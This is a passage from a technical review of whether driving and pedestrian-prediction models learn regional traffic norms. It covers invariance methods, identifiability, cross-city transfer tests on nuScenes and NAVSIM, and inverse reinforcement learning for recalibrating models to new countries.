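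The styles were not cultural, however. The simulated environments differed only in one number in a program, whereas two real towns would also differ in their roads, crowds and policing. The paper also tests styles on real recordings, but the researchers grouped people by average speed and type of road user, so those "styles" partly reflect physical differences between the types. Liu and colleagues also say that they did not separate left- and right-hand traffic from social distance within the style group. That group therefore combines what this report calls conventions, codified rules and cultural norms.

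### Patterns that hold everywhere may not be physical

Liu and colleagues define their invariant variables as physical laws, but the penalty can only measure whether a pattern holds at every training site. If all the recordings come from France, Germany and the United States, keeping to the right is as constant as braking. Adding recordings from Japan, where traffic keeps left, would show that it is a convention. If a social behaviour is the same in every country, adding more regions can't distinguish it from a physical law.

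Comparing regions may fail to show that walking pace is partly a choice. Chattaraj and colleagues found that people walking alone kept almost the same pace in India and Germany. Most people can walk faster than that, so they partly choose their pace, although the effort of walking also limits it. A method that looks for patterns that stay constant across regions would group this pace with the laws of motion.

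Physical conditions can also vary by place. On an icy road where a car can decelerate at only 1.5 m/s², the stopping distance at 10 metres per second is $10 + 10^2/(2 \times 1.5) = 43.3$ metres, so even at 40 metres no driver can stop. Suppose that drivers in B are just as willing to give way as those in A, but the road is this icy in five out of every eight recordings. Drivers stop in 80 per cent of the remaining recordings, which is 30 per cent of all recordings. This is the same rate as in the original example, but here it results from the weather.

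If the model also received a measurement of the road's grip, it could predict stopping distances in both regions with one formula. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly point out that in science, phenomena that look unrelated turn out to obey the same law once somebody describes them with the right variables. Likewise, drivers in A and B could be equally ready to follow a norm under Bicchieri's conditions and differ only in what they believe about other drivers. Whether a pattern counts as invariant therefore depends on what the model can observe.

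Researchers disagree about whether norms are invariant or vary between environments. Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues adopted much of Liu and colleagues' framework and used the same simulated data, but they class traffic laws and social norms as invariant features and only motion styles as variable. They give the distance people keep from each other as an example of the influence of social norms, yet this distance is what differs between environments in the simulated data.

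They also checked whether the model finds the same hidden factors each time by training it five times from different starting points and comparing the results, after allowing for rescaling and rotation. The style factor was nearly the same in every run, with an average correlation of 0.956. For the invariant factor, which they associate with physical laws, the correlation was 0.049. Yet a model that used only the invariant factor had an error of 0.105, against 0.219 for one that used only the style factor. Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues suggest that past paths contain too little information to recover the invariant factor, since learning that people avoid obstacles, for instance, would require images of the surroundings. A factor can therefore improve predictions, and even transfer between sites, without being a stable representation of physics.

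### When hidden factors can be identified

A hidden factor is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it, apart from harmless changes such as a different scale. Courtesy in the icy version of region B is not identifiable, because rude drivers on dry roads would produce the same rate of stopping. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, cite a 1999 result showing that this problem is general. Without further assumptions, different sets of hidden factors can explain the same observations equally well, even if the factors do not influence one another and researchers collect more data of the same kind.

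Data from several regions can help, but the guarantees for the invariance penalty are weak. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed the method on classification problems with unlimited data from each environment. In the linear case, it finds the invariant features only if there are more environments than dimensions of environment-specific variation. If towns differ in ten independent ways, the method needs recordings from at least eleven towns. In the nonlinear case, a model can look almost perfectly invariant in training and still behave like an ordinarily trained model in a sufficiently different region. If local cues in that region predict the opposite outcomes, the model can misclassify almost every case.

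The practical version of the penalty can do worse than ordinary training. Kamath and colleagues constructed a problem in which a stable feature matches the right answer 90 per cent of the time in every environment. A second feature matches it 80 and 75 per cent of the time in the two training environments but only 10 per cent in the test environment. The test loss was 0.18 for the truly invariant solution, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the practical method. Gupta and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no method for discarding unstable patterns had convincingly beaten ordinary training.

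Other researchers try to recover both the factors that regions share, which they call content, and the local ones, which they call style. Earlier results for nonlinear data required at least $2d_S + 1$ regions, where $d_S$ is the number of style dimensions, so ten dimensions would require 21 regions. Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains*, proved that two regions can be enough if their styles differ sufficiently and style is statistically independent of content. That independence is plausible for handwriting and images, where any digit can appear in any colour, but less plausible for traffic, because whether drivers give way may well depend on how wide and busy the road is.

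*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the independence requirement with the assumption that a small change in content and a small change in style alter the data in perpendicular directions. That is also doubtful for traffic, since both a worse road surface and a less courteous driver can show up as a car that slows down less. If the assumption holds only approximately, the method still recovers the content, but traces of content get into the style. This is a problem for someone studying norms, because the norm is in the style. The proof also requires the content to have the same distribution in every region. Pittsburgh and New Delhi would not meet that condition, because their traffic densities and vehicles differ.

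A third line of work tries to recover the causes behind the data and how they affect one another. Ng and colleagues allow nonlinear relations and let several causes change at once between regions, without knowing which ones. Suppose policing affects what drivers expect of each other, and these expectations affect whether they give way. Ng and colleagues' formula requires at least 14 suitably different regions to recover this chain of three variables. Even then, the recovered variable for giving way could still be mixed with the one for expectations. Ng and colleagues have tested the method only on simulated data with three hidden variables.

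*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) requires far fewer regions if all the relations are linear. The number grows only with the logarithm of the number of hidden factors, so going from 10 factors to 1,000 roughly triples it. The paper also gives guarantees for limited amounts of data, which most earlier work lacks. But for any two factors, there must be a region in which the first changes and the second does not, and another in which the reverse happens. A change in this model also means fixing a factor at a set value, as when a biologist switches off a gene.

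To separate courtesy from policing in this way, researchers would need one place where only courtesy differed and another where only policing did. Such cases are rare because countries that differ in one often differ in the other, and in their roads and vehicles. Adding more countries to the training data helps only if some break that pattern, or if researchers measure road grip, policing and traffic directly instead of leaving the model to infer them.

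## Training in one region and testing in another

A direct way to find out how much a model depends on its home region is to test it somewhere else. In zero-shot transfer, researchers train a model in one region and test it in another without adjusting it. The accuracy or safety it loses is the transfer gap. Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measure the gap as an error ratio:

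$$R = \frac{\text{error in the new city}}{\text{error in the training city}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the model does as well in the new city as in the one where it was trained, and a ratio of 2 means its error doubles. Different norms in the new city can raise the ratio, but so can unfamiliar roads, driving on the other side of the road, or too little training data.

### From Boston to Singapore and back

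Naeinian and colleagues tested end-to-end planners, which turn camera images directly into a path for the car. They used nuScenes, a set of drives recorded in Boston, where traffic keeps right, and Singapore, where it keeps left. The training sets were small, with 2.1 hours of driving from Boston and 1.7 from Singapore. They trained each planner on one city, then tested how well it predicted the human driver's path over the next three seconds in both cities.

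The standard planner used an image encoder (the part of the network that turns pictures into features) already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. After training in Boston, its average path error was 0.60 metres there and 5.86 metres in Singapore, a ratio of 9.77. The collision rate of its planned paths rose from 0.32 to 6.19 per cent, a ratio of 19.34 in the paper's main table but 19.43 in its abstract. After training in Singapore, its path error rose only from 0.87 metres there to 1.11 metres in Boston, a ratio of 1.28.

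In Singapore, the planner was off by an average of 3.55 metres one second ahead, which is too large an error for mistakes about local courtesy to explain. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² covers only 2 metres less in the first second than one that carries on, so even a planner that was wrong about every decision to give way would be off by only about 2 metres. The planner probably got something more basic wrong, such as the car's speed or which lane it belonged in. Left-hand traffic, which is a convention rather than a cultural norm, may account for part of the error.

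The ratio also compares errors from two different cities, and one city may be harder to predict than the other. Comparing the visiting planner with a local one on the same streets is safer. In Singapore, the Boston planner's error was 6.7 times the local planner's (5.86 metres against 0.87). In Boston, the Singapore planner's error was 1.85 times the local planner's (1.11 metres against 0.60). The Boston planner still does worse away from home, but these two ratios are much closer together than 9.77 and 1.28. *STEP* (2025), a platform for testing prediction models, includes a similar comparison on German roundabouts between models trained mostly on American data and models trained on German data.

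The error ratio can differ greatly between the two directions of transfer even when both models have learned the same thing. Suppose 95 per cent of drivers give way in region C and 60 per cent in region D. A model trained in either region will predict that every driver gives way, and will be wrong 5 per cent of the time in C and 40 per cent in D. The error ratio is therefore 8 from C to D and 0.125 from D to C.

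### Changing the image encoder

Naeinian and colleagues also swapped the image encoder while keeping the rest of the planner and its driving data the same. One replacement, I-JEPA, learns from unlabelled images by predicting the features of hidden parts from the visible parts. The researchers trained it on nuScenes images and froze it while the planner learned to drive in Boston. With wide images of 224 by 392 pixels, the path error was 0.79 metres in Boston and 0.95 in Singapore, a ratio of 1.20, and the collision rate was lower in Singapore. With square images of 224 by 224 pixels, the path error was 0.61 metres in Boston and 4.05 in Singapore, a ratio of 6.64.

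Both planners learned from the same Boston drives, so neither was trained on how people drive in Singapore. If unfamiliar local norms had caused most of the gap, changing the shape of the images could not have removed it.

The test was probably not fully zero-shot, because nuScenes covers both cities and Naeinian and colleagues do not mention leaving Singapore out when they trained the encoder. Seeing Singapore's streets in training may have helped, but it was not enough on its own, because the encoder with square images had the same exposure.

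The low ratio is also uncertain. All the results come from single training runs, and a supplementary table gives the wide-image planner's error in Boston as 1.38 metres instead of 0.79, which would make the ratio 0.69. A planner with the same encoder, trained in Singapore, had an error of 2.50 metres there, compared with 0.95 for the planner trained in Boston. It is hard to see how a difference in norms could make the Boston-trained planner so much more accurate in Singapore than the one trained there.

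Even the direction of the asymmetry depends on the encoder. With a larger I-JEPA encoder trained on ImageNet, the ratio was 9.78 from Boston to Singapore and 1.11 from Singapore to Boston when the encoder was frozen. When the encoder was trained along with the planner, the ratios were 6.12 and 7.67. A planner can also have a low ratio because it performs poorly in both cities. A planner with a DINOv2 encoder had a ratio of 1.03 from Singapore to Boston because its error was already 3.69 metres in Singapore, where it was trained.

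### Four cities on one benchmark

NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, has recordings from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. It briefly simulates each planned path and scores it out of 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, keeping a safe distance, making progress and driving smoothly. Naeinian and colleagues trained TransFuser, a planner that uses cameras and laser scans, on each city separately and on all four together.

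| Trained on | Hours of training data | Score in Las Vegas | Score in Boston | Score in Pittsburgh | Score in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 72.7 | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston | 12.1 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 9.7 | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore | 5.8 | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |
| All four | 100.3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |

All three American planners scored higher in Singapore than the planner trained there, most likely because Singapore supplied less than six hours of data. Singapore was the hardest city for every planner, including its own. Adding the American recordings to Singapore's raised the score there from 41.0 to 59.9. Much of what the local planner lacked was therefore general driving skill that it could have learned in another country.

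The Las Vegas planner lost 34 points in Pittsburgh, a city in the same country where people drive on the same side of the road. In Singapore it scored only 10 points lower than in Pittsburgh. Before attributing a gap between countries to culture, researchers should measure the gap between two cities in one country.

### Remembered streets and unseen traffic

A transfer gap can also look too large because the score in the training region is too high. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6 per cent of the test scenes in NAVSIM's first version lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They retrained several planners on a new split with separate areas for training and testing, then compared them with the original versions on scenes that neither had trained on. The retrained planners that used cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower than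 the originals, and almost all of the drop occurred at places that the original training drives had passed. The original planners could even map stretches of road that no camera could see, because they had memorised them.

On nuScenes, another planner's collision rate rose from 0.08 to 0.79 per cent when it was trained and tested on separate streets within the same two cities, but its path error rose by only a quarter. Memory of familiar streets may therefore explain a good part of the nineteenfold rise in collisions on transfer between Boston and Singapore, but much less of the rise in path error.

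Leaving the same city out of the training data can produce a large loss there or none, depending on the planner and the benchmark. When Poh and colleagues left out Pittsburgh, two planners lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, had run a similar test with a different planner on NAVSIM's second version and found no loss, with the planner scoring 39.0 in Pittsburgh when the city was in its training data and 42.7 when it was not. Part of that test uses artificially rendered views away from the recorded route, whereas Poh and colleagues used only the original recordings.

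Löwens and colleagues also tested how much the NAVSIM score depends on seeing other road users. They replaced the planner's camera images with stored features from earlier drives past the same spot. The planner received its own speed, acceleration and navigation command, but no information about current traffic. It still scored 91.1 on the first version of the benchmark, compared with 93.7 with cameras. In that version, other vehicles replay their recorded movements whatever the planner does. The car's initial speed and acceleration also often show that the human driver had already begun to brake.

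If a planner can score 91 without seeing the pedestrians, the score is little evidence that it has learned when to give way to them. Removing the cameras lowers scores more on benchmarks with more interaction. On Bench2Drive, which has longer simulated routes built around encounters with traffic, it cut the share of routes completed successfully from 30.5 to 9.5 per cent.

### Predicting where other road users will go

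Models that predict other people's movements are more directly relevant to norms. *Beyond Features* (Demmler, Häringer and colleagues, 2025) compared "driving cultures" using recordings from Stuttgart, Germany, and Sunnyvale, California, made with the same kind of test vehicle. Its model predicts six paths for each road user, and the error is the average distance between the actual path and the closest predicted one.

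The model trained in Sunnyvale had an error of 0.43 metres there and 0.93 metres in Stuttgart. The model trained in Stuttgart had an error of 0.50 metres there but only 0.39 metres in Sunnyvale, which was lower than the Sunnyvale model's error. Demmler and colleagues attribute this to the size and variety of the German data, which mixes town and country roads, while more of the Sunnyvale data comes from highways. A model trained on data from both places performed best in both.

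Demmler and colleagues also tested a model trained on Argoverse 2, a dataset of driving in American cities, on their own recordings. The model had difficulty keeping its predicted paths on the road at a roundabout, because its training data contained few roundabouts. This failure occurred when the model was tested in a different country, but it comes from road design and would presumably disappear if American cities had more roundabouts.

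Transfer is also uneven within the United States. Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, trained three prediction models on Argoverse 2 and tested them on Waymo, and vice versa. The smallest model transferred best from Argoverse 2 to Waymo. All three transferred poorly in the other direction, even though Waymo is the larger dataset, so more training data does not guarantee better transfer. Both datasets contain only American driving, so better transfer in one direction than the other is not evidence of national norms.

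*Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (2025) reports that existing methods for predicting whether a pedestrian will cross did up to 15 per cent worse on a new dataset of Indian streets than on standard datasets. This drop alone doesn't measure how well the methods transfer between regions, because the new recordings include poor light, hidden pedestrians and crossings without signals, and a model trained in India might do just as badly on them.

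### Surprise in a predictive world model

Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, ran a transfer test on world models. The models receive the positions, speeds, headings and types of up to 21 road users, but no images, so they can't pick up sign colours or paving. Each model compresses the first 30 steps of a recording into a list of numbers and uses it to predict the corresponding list for the next 20 steps. The surprise score is the average squared difference between the predicted list and the one that the model computes from what actually happened:

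$$s = \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert z_{\text{pred}} - z_{\text{target}} \rVert^2$$

Here $d$ is the length of the list, which is 512 in these models. Jaiswal trained two groups of models on 63,000 scenarios each. The first group's scenarios came from nuPlan, a dataset of driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. The second group's were drawn at random from nuPlan and Argoverse 2 combined. Jaiswal then tested both groups on 24,988 other scenarios from Argoverse 2. Jaiswal describes these as coming from Miami and Austin, although Demmler and colleagues list six cities for that dataset. The average surprise over three training runs was 0.273 for nuPlan alone and 0.228 for the mixture, which is 16.5 per cent lower.

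Jaiswal concludes that geographic diversity matters more than the amount of data, but the mixed training set also included recordings from Argoverse 2, the source of the test data. The combined pool held about 63,000 scenarios from nuPlan and 200,000 from Argoverse 2, so roughly three-quarters of a random sample would have come from Argoverse 2. The experiment therefore compares models trained on no Argoverse 2 data with models trained mostly on Argoverse 2 data. Jaiswal also counts nuPlan as one geography, although its data comes from two countries, one where people drive on the left and one where they drive on the right.

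One result does support training on diverse data. A model trained on all 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenarios had a surprise score of 0.264, worse than the model trained on the mixture, even though all its training data came from the same source as the test data. But this was a single run, and training became unstable after about 30 epochs (passes through the data). Jaiswal used the best version from before that point and advises caution.

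Surprise scores are also hard to compare between models, because each model's score is computed from its own internal numbers. Halving all of those numbers would cut the score to a quarter, even though the model had learned nothing. A model could also lower its score by leaving out details that are hard to predict, such as whether a driver will stop for someone at the kerb.

In an earlier paper, *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2026), Jaiswal found that surprise scores were highest in crowded scenes near junctions with crossing pedestrians and lowest where a few vehicles moved in parallel lanes. An average over thousands of scenes therefore depends heavily on how busy they are. To learn about norms from these scores, researchers would have to compare scenes that differ only in whether the driver stops.

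### Pedestrian models in Germany and Japan

The virtual-reality study in Saarbrücken and Tokyo is a better test, because everyone crossed the same street and the researchers predicted specific choices. Each participant completed 60 trials, 15 of them with a zebra crossing nearby. Zhang and colleagues trained several kinds of model on each country's data and tested them on the other's. The inputs covered what happened before the person stepped into the road, such as how long they had waited, how fast they walked and how many gaps in traffic they had let pass. The table compares local models, trained in the same country as the people being tested, with visiting models, trained in the other country. The figures for gaps and zebra crossings come from neural networks, and those for paths from random forests, which average many decision trees.

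| Prediction | Japan: local model | Japan: German model | Germany: local model | Germany: Japanese model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gap chosen (error in seconds) | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Whether the person uses the zebra crossing (% wrong) | 5.7 | 9.1 | 5.7 | 8.8 |
| Path of people who cross directly, predicted before they step out (error in metres) | 0.79 | 1.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
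| The same path, predicted as they step out (error in metres) | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Predictions of gap choice transferred almost perfectly between the countries, even though the Japanese participants were more cautious. One reason is that the models' typical error of about a second was larger than the difference between the countries. Among people who had let more than five gaps pass, the average accepted gap was 5.4 to 5.8 seconds in Germany and 5.8 to 6.2 seconds in Japan. A model that missed this difference of about 0.4 seconds would lose little accuracy. The inputs also contained some information about each person's caution, because someone who has already waited a long time and turned down several gaps is probably careful in either country.

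Zhang and colleagues also merged the two datasets and trained one model with a country label and one without. For gap choice, the model without the label did slightly better (an average error of 1.06 seconds against 1.08). Because the models received each person's behavior so far as input, this suggests that people who had behaved alike chose gaps in much the same way in both countries, or that the remaining difference was too small for a label to help.

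When a model was tested in another region, its wrong predictions about zebra crossings rose by more than half, although its accuracy fell only from about 94 to 91 per cent. The loss also depended on the type of model. A random forest trained in Germany was 83 per cent accurate in Japan, compared with 92 per cent for one trained in Japan. Both types of model had the same inputs, so part of this gap came from the method and not from differences between people in the two countries.

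The gap between the imported and local models was largest for the paths of people who crossed directly, but only the German model did worse than the local one. Before a person stepped out, its error in Japan was 80 per cent higher than the Japanese model's, whereas the Japanese model did better in Germany than the German one. When the models also received the person's distance from the zebra crossing and the positions and speeds of the cars at the moment of stepping out, the German model's error in Japan was only 9 per cent higher.

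This is roughly what one would expect if the countries differed in where people choose to cross but not in how they then walk. It does not prove a cultural norm, because the added inputs largely reveal the chosen route, and the virtual traffic may have come from the unfamiliar side for the Japanese participants. With neural networks, the German model's error in Japan was still 54 per cent higher than the local model's after the person had stepped out.

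### Reading a large or a small gap

A large gap in performance between two regions shows that a model depends on something that differs between them. To attribute the gap to norms, researchers would have to show that it is larger than the gap between comparable cities in one country, and that the errors are concentrated in moments when drivers are free to choose what to do. If a planner drifts off an empty road in the new region, it has a problem with roads or cameras. A planner that handles the empty road well but predicts that drivers will stop where they usually carry on is more likely to be applying a norm from its training region. None of the planner tests breaks down its errors in this way.

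Overall accuracy can also stay high when a model has completely failed to learn local norms. In the earlier example, a model is trained in region A, where 80 per cent of drivers stop for a waiting pedestrian, and tested in region B, where 30 per cent do. Suppose such encounters make up 2 per cent of the test scenes, and the model is right in 95 per cent of the other scenes in both regions. Its accuracy in the encounters falls from 80 to 30 per cent, but its overall accuracy falls only from 94.7 to 93.7 per cent.

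A small gap therefore has at least three possible explanations. People in the two regions may follow the same norm. The model may have learned several norms and use the scene to select the one that applies, which is possible if its training data covered varied places or people. Or the measure may not capture the norm, which is largely true of NAVSIM's score.

Researchers first need to check whether people in the two regions behave differently in comparable scenes, because otherwise there is no difference for the model to capture. If people do behave differently, the model's predictions for those scenes should differ between the regions by about the same amount. If the predictions stay the same, the model has not captured the local norm, even if its overall score differs little between the regions.

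## Recovering local preferences from behaviour and recalibrating with little data

Transfer tests measure how much worse a model performs in a new region, but they seldom show which choices people there make differently. Researchers try to measure those choices with inverse reinforcement learning, which uses recorded behaviour to estimate a few numbers that describe what people seem to care about. If these numbers differ between drivers in two countries with similar cars and roads, the difference could reflect a norm.

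### From choices to weights

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, such as points in a game, and the computer searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the researcher assumes that people already act to earn a high reward, then looks for the reward that would explain their behaviour.

Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a driver thinks of several possible paths, such as staying in lane or moving over, judges how each would turn out, and picks one. A path $\zeta$ has a list of features $f_\zeta$, such as its speed, discomfort and risk. Its reward is the weighted sum $\theta^\top f_\zeta$, where $\theta$ holds one weight per feature. People don't always choose the best path, so the model gives each one a probability that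 rises with its reward:

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{\sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta^\top f_{\zeta'}}}$$

The computer then searches for the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. At each step it compares the average features of the recorded paths with the averages the model predicts. If drivers brake hard more often than the model predicts, the computer lowers the penalty on hard braking. It stops when the averages match.

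Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed this version in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using over 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On new trips, the model's most likely route matched the real one for 78.8 per cent of the distance, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

Two features are enough to describe the driver 40 metres from a waiting pedestrian: the seconds the driver loses, and whether the pedestrian has to wait. Suppose stopping costs the driver 5 seconds. If each lost second has a cost of $\theta_1$ and making the pedestrian wait has a cost of $\theta_2$, the formula becomes

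$$P(\text{stop}) = \frac{e^{-5\theta_1}}{e^{-5\theta_1} + e^{-\theta_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_2 - 5\theta_1)}}$$

In region A, 80 per cent of drivers stop. Suppose that this falls to 60 per cent on busier roads, where stopping takes 10 seconds. The weights $\theta_1 = 0.2$ and $\theta_2 = 2.4$ fit both figures. In region B, the rates are 30 and 14 per cent, which fit weights of 0.2 and 0.15. Drivers in the two regions mind a lost second equally, but those in A are as likely to stop as to carry on when stopping takes 12 seconds ($2.4/0.2$), while those in B reach that point at less than one second. This is close to what people mean by a difference in courtesy.

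The physics goes into the list of possible paths, not into the weights. If the pedestrian is only 15 metres ahead, no path on the list includes stopping in time, so drivers who carry on do not affect $\theta_2$. The method therefore separates forced motion from free choice, provided the researcher lists the possible paths correctly. If the road in B was icy and the researcher assumed it was dry, drivers who could not stop would look discourteous.

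### Different weights, same behaviour

The example needed two kinds of road because all three pairs of weights below would fit region A equally well if the recordings came only from roads where stopping adds 5 seconds.

| Cost of a lost second, $\theta_1$ | Cost of making the pedestrian wait, $\theta_2$ | Predicted to stop when it costs 5 s | Predicted to stop when it costs 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
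| 0 | 1.4 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 80% | 60% |
| 1 | 6.4 | 80% | 3% |

More recordings of the same kind would not show which row of the table is right. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several rewards can often fit equally well even with unlimited data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this doesn't matter when all the plausible rewards lead to the same result in a given application. Any row will do for someone who only needs predictions for 5-second stops, but someone who wants to compare courtesy between countries needs the right one.

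The problem would be worse if people always chose the best option. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a reward that is the same for every action would then explain any behaviour, because every option ties for best. Multiplying a reward by a positive number would also leave the predicted choices unchanged. The probability formula rules out the constant reward, which would predict that half of drivers stop, but it can't distinguish people who care strongly and choose erratically from people who care less and choose consistently. Ratios such as the 12 seconds avoid this problem because the common factor cancels.

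A weight also absorbs the effect of anything the researcher left out. If drivers in A stop because they fear a fine, and the model has no feature for policing, $\theta_2$ will still be high. Even a correct weight shows only how people act, not why, because it is learned from recordings of movement.

Drivers in the same place also differ from one another. Huang and colleagues fitted separate weights for individual drivers on American motorways, and these reproduced each person's driving better than a single shared set. As with transfer gaps, a difference between two countries' average weights means little unless we also know how much the weights vary among drivers within each country.

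### A German archetype and twelve weights

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied a variant of this method to motorway recordings from Germany, China and the United States. They define driving culture as an informal, collective pattern of behaviour among local drivers that goes beyond obeying traffic regulations. They want to adapt a self-driving car to a country that has little data of its own, by splitting the model into a part that all countries share and a part that each country sets for itself:

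$$Q(s,a) = \Psi(s,a)^\top w$$

$Q$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, including later consequences, which count for less the further off they are. The shared part, $\Psi$, which Lu and colleagues call the driving archetype, is a neural network with twelve outputs. The local part, $w$, which they call the driving culture, is a list of twelve weights. The network receives the car's speed, acceleration and time to collision with vehicles in eight directions, over the last four time steps. Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed. The model uses these inputs to choose the car's next forward and sideways acceleration.

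Lu and colleagues set all twelve weights to 1 and trained the archetype on the full German dataset until its accelerations were close to the recorded ones. They then froze the archetype and adjusted only the weights, using 1.33 per cent of the Chinese data or 2.2 per cent of the American data. If those shares refer to distance, they come to about 87 and 111 kilometres of driving.

The archetype is learned from German data alone, with the weights fixed, so it includes whatever German drivers have in common, whether physical or cultural. The twelve weights then describe how another dataset differs from the German one, whatever the cause. Liu and colleagues' two-encoder model at least compared several sites to identify what they shared.

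The weights are also hard to read as preferences. In the pedestrian example, $\theta_2$ had a meaning because the researcher chose the feature. The archetype's twelve outputs are unlabelled, and doubling all the weights while halving all the outputs would leave every prediction unchanged. Lu and colleagues fit the weights by reducing the squared error in acceleration, so the recalibration is much like refitting the last layer of an ordinary prediction network.

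### Culture or congestion

The recordings differ in speed as well as in the drivers' nationality. Most cars in the German recordings travelled at 15 to 45 metres per second (54 to 162 km/h), while speeds in the Chinese and American recordings were mostly between 0 and 25 metres per second (0 to 90 km/h).

The American recordings come from two motorways in California. The US 101 recordings cover 45 minutes of a morning rush hour, from the build-up of congestion to full congestion, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the German recordings, compares them with the American ones. No vehicle in the American recordings averaged more than 75 km/h, although the limit was 105 km/h. The American roads had five or six lanes in each direction, and the German roads had two or three. American drivers changed lanes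 0.45 times per vehicle, compared with 0.10 in Germany, which Krajewski and colleagues attribute partly to the denser traffic and additional lanes on the American roads. For their Chinese data, Lu and colleagues cite a paper on "typical congestion scenarios" for systems that drive in traffic jams.

Lu and colleagues' analysis of driving styles shows how much congestion affects the results. They ranked drivers by speed and acceleration and labelled the lowest third conservative. In the Chinese data, this group averaged 2.3 metres per second, or about 8 km/h. A driver moving at that speed on a motorway is almost certainly stuck in traffic, whatever their temperament. Even the "aggressive" third of American drivers averaged only 46 km/h.

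The most useful comparison in the paper is between the German model as it stood and the same model after recalibration.

| Error | China: German model | China: recalibrated | US: German model | US: recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision (s) | 5.5 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 0.42 |
| Speed (m/s) | 0.13 | 0.004 | 2.3 | 0.09 |
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.46 |

Five of the six errors fell. The exception is acceleration in the United States, the quantity the recalibration was supposed to improve. Time to collision improved a lot, but one would expect that from adjusting a model of fast, open roads to slow, dense ones. Lu and colleagues don't examine traffic regulations, signs or road infrastructure, and they don't compare drivers at equal speed or density.

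A broader comparison has a similar problem. In *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Car-Following Dynamics*, Taourarti, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025) compared how drivers follow the car ahead in ten datasets from several countries. The distributions overlapped substantially, but a standard car-following formula fitted to American data did much worse on data from elsewhere. Chinese drivers kept the shortest distances, yet their time to collision was high, at around 16 seconds. Taourarti and colleagues suggest that this reflects a distinctive approach to risk, but slow traffic can produce the same pattern, because two cars 8 metres apart and closing at half a metre per second also have 16 seconds before they meet.

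### The baseline and the printed errors

The claim that recalibration saves data is based on a different comparison. Lu and colleagues trained another type of model, an LSTM (a standard recurrent network), from scratch on local data. The LSTM's error in time to collision for China was 2.4 seconds with 80 per cent of the local data and 8.0 seconds with 30 per cent, compared with 1.8 seconds for the recalibrated model. With 5 per cent of the data, the LSTM changed lanes in 53 per cent of Chinese recordings, compared with 33 per cent with all of the data and 32 per cent for the recalibrated model.

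The LSTM was at a disadvantage because it had a different design and was not trained on the German recordings. A fairer test would train it on the German data first and then refit its last layer, or train Lu and colleagues' network from scratch on Chinese data. The paper's headline saving of 98.67 per cent is the share of the Chinese data that the recalibration did not use.

Several of the reported error values also look like mistakes. In one example drive from each country, the recalibrated model's average errors in forward and sideways acceleration are 0.0054 and 0.0117 m/s² for China, and exactly the same for the United States. The LSTM's forward error is 0.0532 in both. When the paper compares whole distributions, the errors for forward acceleration and forward speed in China are both 5.5 × 10⁻⁷, although the two quantities have different units. The same repetition occurs for sideways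 motion and in the American results.

That figure of 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ is also about 23,000 times smaller than the corresponding error for a model trained and tested on all the German data. A German model with twelve adjusted numbers is unlikely to fit Chinese traffic so much better than a local model fits German traffic. The speed error of 0.004 m/s in the table is doubtful too. The recalibrated model's average speed for the fastest third of Chinese drivers is off by 0.3 m/s, so the average error across individual drivers can't be that small, and the table must report a different measure or a wrong number.

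These problems don't show that recalibration failed, but they leave its size uncertain.

### An altruism game with the same physics for everyone

Researchers can use a video game to give every player the same roads, vehicles and rules. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a version of Overcooked in which two players cook onion soup in neighbouring kitchens. The participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other player's were much further away. The participant could pass onions across a bridge, but this used up time in a 60-second round and so reduced their own score. Participants did not know that the other player was a computer program.

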